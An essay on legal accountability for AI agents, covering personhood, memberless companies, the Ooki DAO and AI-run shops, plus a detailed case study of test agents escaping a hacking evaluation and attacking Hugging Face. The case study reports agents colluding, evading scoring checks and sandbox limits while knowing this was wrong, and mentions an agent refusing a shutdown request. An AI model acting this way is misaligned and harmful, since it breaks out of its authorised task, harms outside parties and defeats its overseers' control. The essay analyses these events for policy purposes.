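A court that fines someone has to be able to find the same party later. Suppose it fines an AI agent $10,000, and the company then moves the agent to a newer model, gives the old model another job and starts three copies of it. It is unclear which of them owes the money. Companies change their staff, owners and names too, and governments track them by registration number. A legislature could do the same for AI agents by attaching the debt to a registered identity and its accounts instead of to a model. An owner might then abandon an indebted identity and register a new one, as people sometimes do with companies.

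The agent would also need its own money to pay a judgment against it. Someone would have to receive the court papers, hire a lawyer and decide whether to settle, as directors do for a company. An agent could write to a lawyer itself, but the lawyer wouldn't know which instructions to follow if two copies of the agent disagreed.

A statute can solve these problems by requiring a registration number, a deposit and a human representative. But it can't remove the accountability asymmetry, because it can't make the agent respond to penalties. Tests with fines and threats have had mixed results.

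Anecdotes about AI agents protecting themselves are hard to interpret. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Fortune's staff tested Vendo, a shopping agent from the startup Andon Labs. Vendo refused when one of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. But the staff were also trying to get it to buy firearms and marijuana, so it may only have been turning down odd requests.

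### Limited legal personhood

Legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, and a legislature can grant some without the others. Companies, for example, can't vote. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to pay for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a law.

Suppose the furniture company could register its agent as a limited person with a deposit of $50,000. The agent then does $300,000 of damage to a stranger's server, which the company would otherwise have had to pay for. If the agent is now the only debtor, the stranger gets $50,000 and loses the other $250,000. The legislature could prevent this by making the company pay whatever the deposit doesn't cover. But then the deposit works like insurance, and the agent doesn't need to be a person.

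### A company with no members

An AI system might not need a new legal status if it can control a company that already has one. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that US law may already permit this. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members:

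- A person founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
- She has it adopt an operating agreement, the contract that sets its internal rules, under which it must do whatever an AI system decides.
- She transfers the AI system and some money to the LLC.
- She resigns, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The AI system is still not a legal person, but the company is, and the company can own property, make contracts and sue on the system's instructions.

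The main legal obstacle is that a model statute that many states follow dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule. Other scholars, such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer, doubt that courts would accept an interpretation so far from what legislators intended. Founders might also get around the rule with two LLCs that are each other's only member.

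A memberless company would give victims a defendant with a name, an address for court papers and perhaps some assets. But if it broke the law, no shareholder would lose money and no director would risk prison. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki warned that this would make such companies well suited to crime. A state could dissolve a company for misconduct, but LoPucki expected the company to move to a state or country with looser rules. The founder is a better target because she could still be liable for her own carelessness in setting up the company, if someone can find her.

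### The Ooki DAO

Some organizations have tried to operate without anyone in charge. A *decentralized autonomous organization* (DAO) runs on software on a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger. People who hold the DAO's digital tokens vote on changes.

The company bZeroX LLC ran software that let anyone with a suitable cryptocurrency wallet bet on the prices of digital currencies with borrowed money. It held administrator keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and direct customers' funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later named Ooki DAO. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of such trading, the founders believed this would put the business beyond regulators' reach. The CFTC sued the DAO in 2022 for trading without registration and failing to check customers' identities.

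The CFTC first needed a way to deliver the court papers. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* reports that the agency used the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website, and that the judge accepted this method.

It also needed a defendant the law recognized. The statute applies to any "person", a term that includes associations. The CFTC argued that everyone who voted with their tokens had joined a group whose common purpose was to govern the software, as Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* explains. Such a group can be an *unincorporated association*, which exists in law even if nobody registers it. Judge William Orrick agreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023). He ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 ($214,514 for each of three violations),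 stop breaking the law and shut down its website.

Because nobody appeared for the DAO, Orrick took the CFTC's factual claims as true. He considered the absence a "strategic decision". Four outside groups submitted arguments about the legal status of DAOs, but the ruling is still weaker guidance than one in a fully contested case.

The judgment also left open who has to pay. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* reports that no member was personally liable under it, though the CFTC could pursue individuals later. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* adds that it is unclear who counts as a member for that purpose. In March 2023, in a separate lawsuit over a theft from the platform, a California court let customers argue that the token holders were business partners, who are normally each liable for all of a partnership's debts. The token holders would have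 been better protected from personal liability if they had organized as an ordinary registered company.

Orrick found a defendant by looking for the people who had voted. If AI agents had held all the tokens, he would have had to look for the people behind the agents, and he might not have been able to identify anyone.

### The case for and against personhood

Supporters of AI personhood argue that it would give victims a fund and a clear defendant, and give the AI system an incentive to behave well. But lawmakers can provide the first two without personhood. Compulsory insurance creates a fund, and under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, a company must answer for each self-driving car. Only the incentive argument seems to require the AI system itself to have rights.

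In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that future AI systems with goals of their own should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. If people can switch off such a system at will, and it can't legally keep anything, they argue, each side may do best by disempowering the other first, even though both would be better off at peace. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. With these rights, both sides could gain from trading with each other, and would lose those gains in a conflict.

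Suppose an AI system expects to earn and keep $100,000 a year for ten years. It could also steal $300,000, with a 50% chance that a court finds out and takes away its right to trade. The theft would cost it $500,000 on average in lost earnings, which is more than it would gain. If the law didn't let the system keep its earnings, it would have no earnings to lose by stealing.

This works only for a system that cares about what it will own in ten years, and as DeBardeleben argues, most current systems have no such lasting preferences. It also requires courts that can enforce judgments against a system that may be better than people at hiding money. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* mentions another worry, that personhood would let AI systems legally accumulate wealth and power. The argument for personhood may matter for future AI systems, but it is not a reason to make an invoice agent a legal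 person now.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant oppose making AI systems legal persons in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), though they accept that a legislature could do so. They worry that people would use this status to avoid liability, and that an AI system could violate others' rights without anyone being able to hold it to account.

They use the International Tin Council as a warning. Governments set up this body to stabilize the price of tin, and it ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court held in 1989 that the member governments did not have to pay, because the Council was a separate legal person. (They later paid part of the debt in a settlement.)

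Owners can misuse ordinary companies in the same way, and societies tolerate this because limited liability encourages people to invest. Courts can also make owners pay if they abuse limited liability badly enough. But a company has directors and employees whom the law can punish directly. An AI person might have none, so protecting its owners from liability would harm victims more.

### US states that deny AI personhood

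By about July 2026, legislators in twelve US states had introduced bills that deny AI systems personhood, declare them not conscious or do something similar, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had passed such laws.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates the first three to 2022, 2023 and 2024. In late June it still listed Tennessee's bill as pending, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

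These bills differ in scope. Idaho and Utah bar government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person, as Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* explains. Tennessee's bill excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Ohio's proposal goes further and would also stop AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, as Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports.

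Representative Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wants to stop companies from shifting blame onto their software. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he gives the example of a company that blames its self-driving car for a crash. The aim is reasonable, but *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* objects that courts can already hold companies responsible. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small Canadian example. Denying personhood to AI also doesn't by itself prevent Bayern's arrangement, in which the company is the legal person and follows an AI system's instructions. Ohio's ban on AI executives would come closer to preventing it.

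### Businesses run by AI

Andon Labs has tested how much of a business an AI system can run. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff.

An archived copy of Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and lists the agent Luna as "Owner". In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna claimed to own the business and said "the store's success or failure is on me", but the contracts suggest otherwise.

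| | Who was on the hook |
|---|---|
| Lease: three years at $7,500 a month | Andon Labs |
| Starting money: $100,000 and a company card | Andon Labs |
| Staff contracts and pay | Andon Labs |
| Losses | Andon Labs |

Under the lease terms reported in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the rent comes to $270,000 over three years, so the landlord has a claim on Andon Labs even if Luna spends all of its $100,000. The founders also helped with the lease and permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

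Reports differ on how much the shop has lost. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relies on the New York Times, puts the loss at $62,000 after four months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a September visitor who found that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, a loss of $40,000. The two figures may include different costs.

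In August, Luna, an AI store manager, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The decision was therefore a hybrid one, although Petersson, a co-founder, had told Fortune in June that the company's agents ran businesses with no human decision-makers.

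Luna also posted an employee's salary in a Slack channel that other staff could read. An employee who wanted to complain about that would have to go to her legal employer, Andon Labs.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the company has repeated the experiment with a café in Stockholm, where it again signed the lease. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) repeats a story that the café's agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Andon Labs could absorb such mistakes and was watching for them. In September it began offering its software, Pion, to other businesses through a waitlist, and some of them may be less careful about who employs the staff and who covers the losses.

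### Companies and AI systems as group agents

A company can answer for itself even when no single person in it made the decision. The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that companies and AI systems can both pursue goals and affect the world without being human, so if a company can bear responsibility, an AI system might too.

List's earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit explains why a group's decision can differ from what its members think. Suppose the furniture company pays an invoice only if the timber arrived and the account is genuine. A clerk, a supervisor and a piece of software each judge both conditions.

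| | Did the timber arrive? | Is the account genuine? | Should we pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisor | Yes | No | No |
| Software | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company decides each of the two questions by majority vote and acts on the answers, it pays the invoice, although two of the three assessments were against paying. The procedure produced the payment, so the company as a whole, or whoever designed the procedure, has to answer for it.

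List and Pettit think that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options in moral terms, and controls which one it takes. A company can meet these conditions through its procedures, such as having a committee review the ethics of a contract. An invoice agent faces a choice between paying and not paying, and has some control over which it does, but it is disputed whether current AI systems make moral judgments or only produce text that resembles them. List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone else has taken on liability for them.

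The comparison between AI systems and companies works less well for penalties. A fine influences a company through people who want to keep their jobs and bonuses, but an AI system has no such people.

### Human-AI groups

The law could also treat people and software that decide together as a single actor. Beckers and Teubner (2023) consider this idea in *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?*. They argue that human and algorithmic actions are sometimes so intertwined that nobody can attribute the result to an individual. They ask whether such a hybrid could count as a collective actor, and whether its accountability should be centralized or distributed among those involved.

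Treating a human-AI group as answerable for itself adds little if one company employs the people and runs the software, because the company is already a collective actor that can answer for both. The idea is more useful when a hybrid spans several companies, as with the patient who received amoxicillin despite a penicillin allergy. Suppose her injury costs $100,000. A centralized scheme could pay her from a fund set up by the four companies, while a distributed one could make each company pay $25,000. Either way, she wouldn't have to prove which company's system lost the record of her allergy. But a careful company would pay as much as a careless one unless the companies could later adjust the shares.

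Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues point out in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems* that we usually hold an individual morally responsible if she caused an outcome, knew what it would involve and could have acted otherwise. Theories of collective responsibility usually require members to know they belong to the group, intend the outcome together and all contribute to it. The doctor, the pharmacy and the drone company may meet neither set of conditions.

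Lyreskog and colleagues prefer to focus on what the parties owe one another in future. For example, the companies might have a duty to patients to make sure that allergy records are passed on at every handoff. This is a good way to prevent further mistakes, but it doesn't settle who should be held responsible for one that has already happened.

### The canine framework

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center take a more practical approach. Their "canine agentic framework", described in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, draws on medieval English animal law and sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organization can answer for them.

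| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | *Pomeranian*: a city's advice chatbot | *Fox*: an open model that thousands of developers copy and change |
| High risk | *Pit bull*: software that prioritizes emergency patients | *Wolf*: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Researchers have compared different kinds of AI agents to animals. A "Pomeranian" has an owner who corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. "Pit bulls" need stricter regulation, but a hospital or manufacturer can still be liable for them. Society mostly tolerates "foxes". The researchers want governments to keep "wolves" away from anything dangerous. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions.

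The framework usefully separates danger from ownership, which debates about "autonomous" AI often confuse. But having an owner doesn't guarantee accountability. Harvard Magazine's example of a Pomeranian is MyCity, a New York City chatbot that told business owners they could take a cut of workers' tips. The city never had to answer for that advice in court.

It can also be hard to tell a wolf from a pit bull that has got loose. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so a company could answer for them, but the magazine presents the attack as a version of the wolf scenario.

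### A copied model with no known operator

An open model can count as a fox while one copy of it counts as a wolf. Suppose someone downloads a model, gives it a cryptocurrency wallet and rented servers, and tells it to make money. She then dies, and nobody else knows the agent exists. It keeps paying its server bills and steals $300,000 from the furniture company.

The model's developer may have done nothing wrong. Harvard Magazine suggests that the creator of an open model could be liable for sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness, but thousands of people may use this model harmlessly. The company that rents out the servers can switch off the agent and hand over payment records, but it had no reason to suspect a theft. A dog tag or a registry would help only if the operator had used it.

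If investigators can identify the operator, the furniture company may have a claim against her estate. If they can't, Weinstock suggests making the agent itself liable, as corporations are, and compensating victims through an industry insurance pool or a government fund.

If the agent were liable, a court could enter a judgment against it, as Judge Orrick did against the Ooki DAO, but the furniture company would still have to collect the money. If a cryptocurrency exchange holds the wallet, the court can order the exchange to freeze it. If only the agent has the password, a judgment against the agent won't give the company access to the wallet.

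Courts don't need to make an AI agent a legal person to seize its money. US law already allows some cases against property itself, such as *United States v. Approximately 64,695 Pounds of Shark Fins*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2008. A legislature could extend that procedure to an ownerless agent's wallet. If the agent had copied itself to other servers, someone would still have to find and switch off each copy.

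## One case in full, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of agents escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Because the agents belonged to OpenAI, Hugging Face didn't have to trace an anonymous crypto wallet to find out whose agents they were. It is still unsettled what OpenAI has to answer for, and to whom.

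### What happened

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a practice target. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's own investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13.

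About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on a model OpenAI also offers to the public, GPT-5.6 Sol, but without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents on an internal software service |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity. They trace it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
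| July 5–7 | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the internal service. They rebuild it and resume hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19–21 | A further alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face and then the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

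Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR all agree that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. The account of events before July 7 comes mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. OpenAI has an interest in how people see those weeks, but it had little reason to invent a warning that its staff failed to act on.

### What people authorized and what they didn't

OpenAI's staff authorized a hacking test, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, but not an attack on another company. METR found that each agent was instructed to use one specified flaw in its target and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach.

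Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to work together. The agents gave one another assignments, and a single agent sent roughly a tenth of them during its active periods. In a company, someone who assigns work gets the authority to do so from a superior. Nobody had given this agent such authority, but other agents still carried out its requests. One possible reason, which METR mentions but did not investigate, is that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings.

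People chose conditions that made an escape more likely. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also let some agents work on a task for far longer than its public products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board. During training, the research model had sometimes been rewarded for getting around restrictions, and OpenAI later found that this behaviour became more common as training went on.

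The agents also did not need the attack to pass their tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers that would pass, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained them. Much of their later activity, including the attack, was aimed at getting around this check, which METR understands OpenAI had never built.

### Which limits failed

The barrier between the agents and the internet failed, and so did the separation between the agents themselves. Until early July, many agents had shared one login to the internal service, a practice Singapore's framework advises against. The written instructions also failed, even though the agents discussed them at length.

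The most important failure for accountability is that people could have stopped the agents and didn't. On June 27, the staff on duty knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board and moving through OpenAI's network. They "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", and OpenAI's report does not include their reasons. Possible reasons are that the agents were supposed to be hacking, so odd activity may not have looked alarming, and that nothing had yet happened to Hugging Face's production systems.

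That excuse is weaker for July 7. By then staff had found that agents controlled the service, but OpenAI still resumed the tests two days after taking the service offline. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board. But another internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May. OpenAI had no reliable way to get this information from the people who had it to the people with the authority to stop the tests.

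OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but METR did not check the claim, and it is easier to design an alarm after studying the attack.

### Three investigations

Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face ran its own investigation of the attack, with help from outside forensic specialists. OpenAI also investigated itself. Its outside lawyers had help from the security company CrowdStrike, and OpenAI decided what to publish.

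METR's investigation was more independent, but OpenAI controlled much of it. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, added one of their seven questions and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

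The three accounts differ on why the agents did it.

- Hugging Face's investigators thought the agent wanted the test's datasets and reference solutions.
- OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online.
- METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

METR's explanation is probably the best of the three for the period it covers, because its researchers had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Hugging Face could see only what the agents did in its systems. Access to the reasoning also affects how culpable the behaviour looks. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models may not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later found that agents recognized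 the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway.

A weakness in METR's evidence is that the transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, analyse most of them. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR found no case in which the model lied, but wasn't confident that it would have caught one.

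METR could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how its staff responded, so it could not ask why they let the June test continue. It has called for investigations with much broader access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. In this case, the investigators would also need to interview the staff on duty.

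### Who bore the consequences

| Bearer | Consequences |
|---|---|
| The research model | OpenAI shut it down, locked away its weights and, on July 25, stopped training it and its derivatives |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public version was still available in August |
| OpenAI | Repairs to its systems, pauses in training, a delayed release, Senate inquiries and lawsuits |
| Sam Altman, its chief executive | Questions from senators, and a Florida lawsuit that began before the attack |
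| OpenAI's staff on duty in June | OpenAI's report does not name them or mention any discipline |
| Hugging Face | Loss of credentials and private code, and the work of responding to the attack |

Shutting down the research model removed it from power, as dismissal removes a clerk. There is no sign that the shutdown punished the model, which OpenAI had never intended to release.

OpenAI paused more of its work in September. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models after it became public that its agents had accessed US government websites. *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* (The Pulse of NH) reports that the company then held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns. These pauses put OpenAI at a disadvantage in a competitive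 industry, but it imposed them on itself and can decide when they end. Bovens's definition requires a forum that can judge the actor, and in this case OpenAI mostly judged itself.

Congress tried to act as a forum. On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Altman to open an inquiry. OpenAI had until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over documents, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026). Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. Refusing an invitation carries no penalty, unlike refusing a subpoena.

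METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify, telling senators that agents now work too fast and do too much for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Hawley announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the following day.

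### The lawsuits

Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, and in September Nvidia agreed to buy it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, was the first to sue over the attack, and California's attorney general followed in November. Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT and later added the agents' break-ins to its arguments.

| | LASST | California | Florida |
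|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | September 29 | November 16 | June 1, with a request for an emergency order on September 28 |
| Defendants | Two OpenAI entities | The same two entities | OpenAI and Altman |
| Main allegation | OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law | OpenAI endangered the public and misled people about safety | OpenAI and Altman hid ChatGPT's dangers |
| What the plaintiff wants | An order against unauthorized access and unsafe development | A similar order, measures to remove the danger, and penalties | Penalties, and limits on developing AI and offering ChatGPT to minors |

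None of the plaintiffs in these suits is asking for money for Hugging Face. All the claims in the table remain allegations, and OpenAI has called LASST's suit "completely without merit".

LASST has a difficult case. It has to show that OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's AB 316 prevents OpenAI from arguing in defence that its agents acted autonomously, but that doesn't prove anyone at OpenAI knew about the access. The June 27 alert may help LASST, though it concerned OpenAI's own network. LASST says no AI agent has hacked it, as far as it knows. It claims harm because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack, but a court may find this harm too indirect.

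California has a stronger position because an attorney general can sue without being a victim. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Other companies' troubles might show that the problem is hard to solve, but they don't explain why OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7.

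Bonta also alleges that an agent escaped from a training run on September 20. He says OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. In its August report, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI missed this target less than a month after setting it.

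California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two entities would together owe $400,000, about the value of the free model access METR used. A court could count far more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate one. The court order would probably still matter more than the penalties to a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March.

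Florida's suit is the only one of the three that names a person. IBTimes Australia's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". That claim concerned ChatGPT's effects on its users and came six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that in September the state cited the agents' break-ins when it asked for an emergency order. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without safeguards from a third party. A separate criminal investigation in Florida also began before the attack.

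### Incidents that nobody outside hears about

California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly reported only 27. Most of these cases may have been minor, and not all were necessarily successful attacks, but regulators and victims can't ask about incidents they haven't heard of.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only months later and could not demand an explanation before that. A parliamentary inquiry then questioned OpenAI. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the intruder in its systems and could disclose the attack within days, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

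### If a human employee had done it

Suppose OpenAI tells a human security tester to break into a practice system by one specified route. She can't, so she breaks into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI will mark her work, and writes in her notes that she knows this is outside her assignment.

OpenAI would probably suspend her as soon as it found out, and then dismiss her. Prosecutors could charge her with hacking, and her notes would help them prove that she meant to do it. Hugging Face could sue her. It might also try to hold OpenAI vicariously liable, although OpenAI could argue that attacking another company was not part of her job.

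The agents' written reasoning is evidence of knowledge, much like the tester's notes, but nobody can prosecute an agent. As Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, put it at the October discussion that Keith covered, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Prosecutors can charge OpenAI or its staff, but nothing published so far shows that any of them wanted the break-in, so lawyers have to look at how the company behaved.

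Much of the case would be the same if the tester had been human. If her managers had caught her misusing the internal network on June 27 and let her carry on, they would have to explain that decision, and so would whoever let her start again on July 7. Judging those two decisions doesn't require a new theory of AI accountability.

The number of participants is harder to match in a human organization. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. A manager who wanted 700 employees to break into another company would have trouble finding them. Many people in the die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues refused to cheat. Among 700 human testers, somebody would probably also have told a manager.

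## The argument that human accountability links all three

People at OpenAI decided to let the hacking test continue on June 27 and to resume testing on July 7, and a court or a regulator can ask them why. Several writers on AI think something similar holds for every AI system, however autonomous it is. If they are right, anyone who follows the chain of accountability far enough will reach people, whether the chain starts in a human organization, an AI-only system or a hybrid. The argument goes like this:

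1. Accountability requires an actor that can explain its conduct to a forum and bear the consequences of the forum's judgment.
2. A human organization can do this only through people.
3. Present AI systems cannot do it.
4. People granted every AI system its authority.
5. Therefore, accountability in all three kinds of system ends with people.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises show that only people could answer for an AI system, not that somebody always can. Police cannot hold a burglar to account if they cannot identify him, even though he is human. The argument also needs the assumption that a forum can find the people behind an AI system and can fairly make them answer for what it did.

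The first premise relies on Bovens's strict definition of accountability. Under looser definitions, an AI system might itself count as accountable, and the argument would fail at this premise.

People also use the conclusion to make three claims: that the law already traces the conduct of AI systems to people, that it should, and that a forum always can. Each needs different evidence. For example, if a legislature requires every AI agent to have a responsible owner, this suggests that legislators think agents should have one, and also that some agents don't.

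### Where the law looks

The claim is mostly right about existing law. The tribunal in *Moffatt* held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake, California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, and the Ninth Circuit decided that only a person can "access" a computer under the US hacking statute. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe the EU AI Act as keeping accountability for AI with humans, or at least with legal entities.

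That last qualification matters because holding a legal entity liable does not always make it easy to hold a person accountable. The judgment against the Ooki DAO, for example, made no member personally liable.

There may also be no person or company that is legally responsible. Everyone involved in the class-booking case is easy to identify, but if they all took reasonable care, none of them is liable to the victims in negligence.

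### The case from bureaucracy

Schmitz and Bryson argue that people should answer for AI systems, at least in government offices. In a democracy, an official may use the state's power because she answers to a superior, who answers to a minister, who answers to voters or their representatives. If nobody answers for an AI system's decision, this chain breaks and voters lose their influence over the decision.

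The chain works only if each person in it responds to rewards and penalties. The political scientists Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge describe a "public service bargain", in which officials give up some freedom to act on their own convictions in return for secure jobs and little blame for decisions that follow the rules. An AI system gains nothing from such a bargain, so the threat of losing it does not deter the system.

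Schmitz and Bryson accept that software can respond to incentives, but object that nobody can rely on the response, because a developer, an operator or a hacker can switch it off or erase the memory it depends on. This is a good answer to experiments like the simulated market in which penalties reduced collusion between AI-run firms. An operator could have told its firm to ignore the penalties, whereas it is much harder to remove a clerk's fear of losing her job.

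The claim that it can never be rational to treat digital systems as legal agents is too strong. Owners can restructure a company overnight to escape a penalty, and the law deals with this while still treating companies as legal persons. The argument requires only the weaker claim that present AI systems don't respond reliably to penalties, which the evidence supports.

Schmitz and Bryson require anyone who answers for an AI system to have "both discretionary space and aversion to punishment". Being exposed to punishment is therefore not enough to make someone suitable for the role.

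| | Power over the decision | Something to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker who must send whatever letter the system drafts | No | Yes |
| Consultant who set up the system, collected her fee and left | Yes, when she set it up | Little |
| The AI system | Yes | Nothing it reliably cares about |
| Manager who can overrule the system or switch it off | Yes | Yes |

Only the manager meets both conditions. If the office disciplines the caseworker for a wrong decision, it makes her a moral crumple zone.

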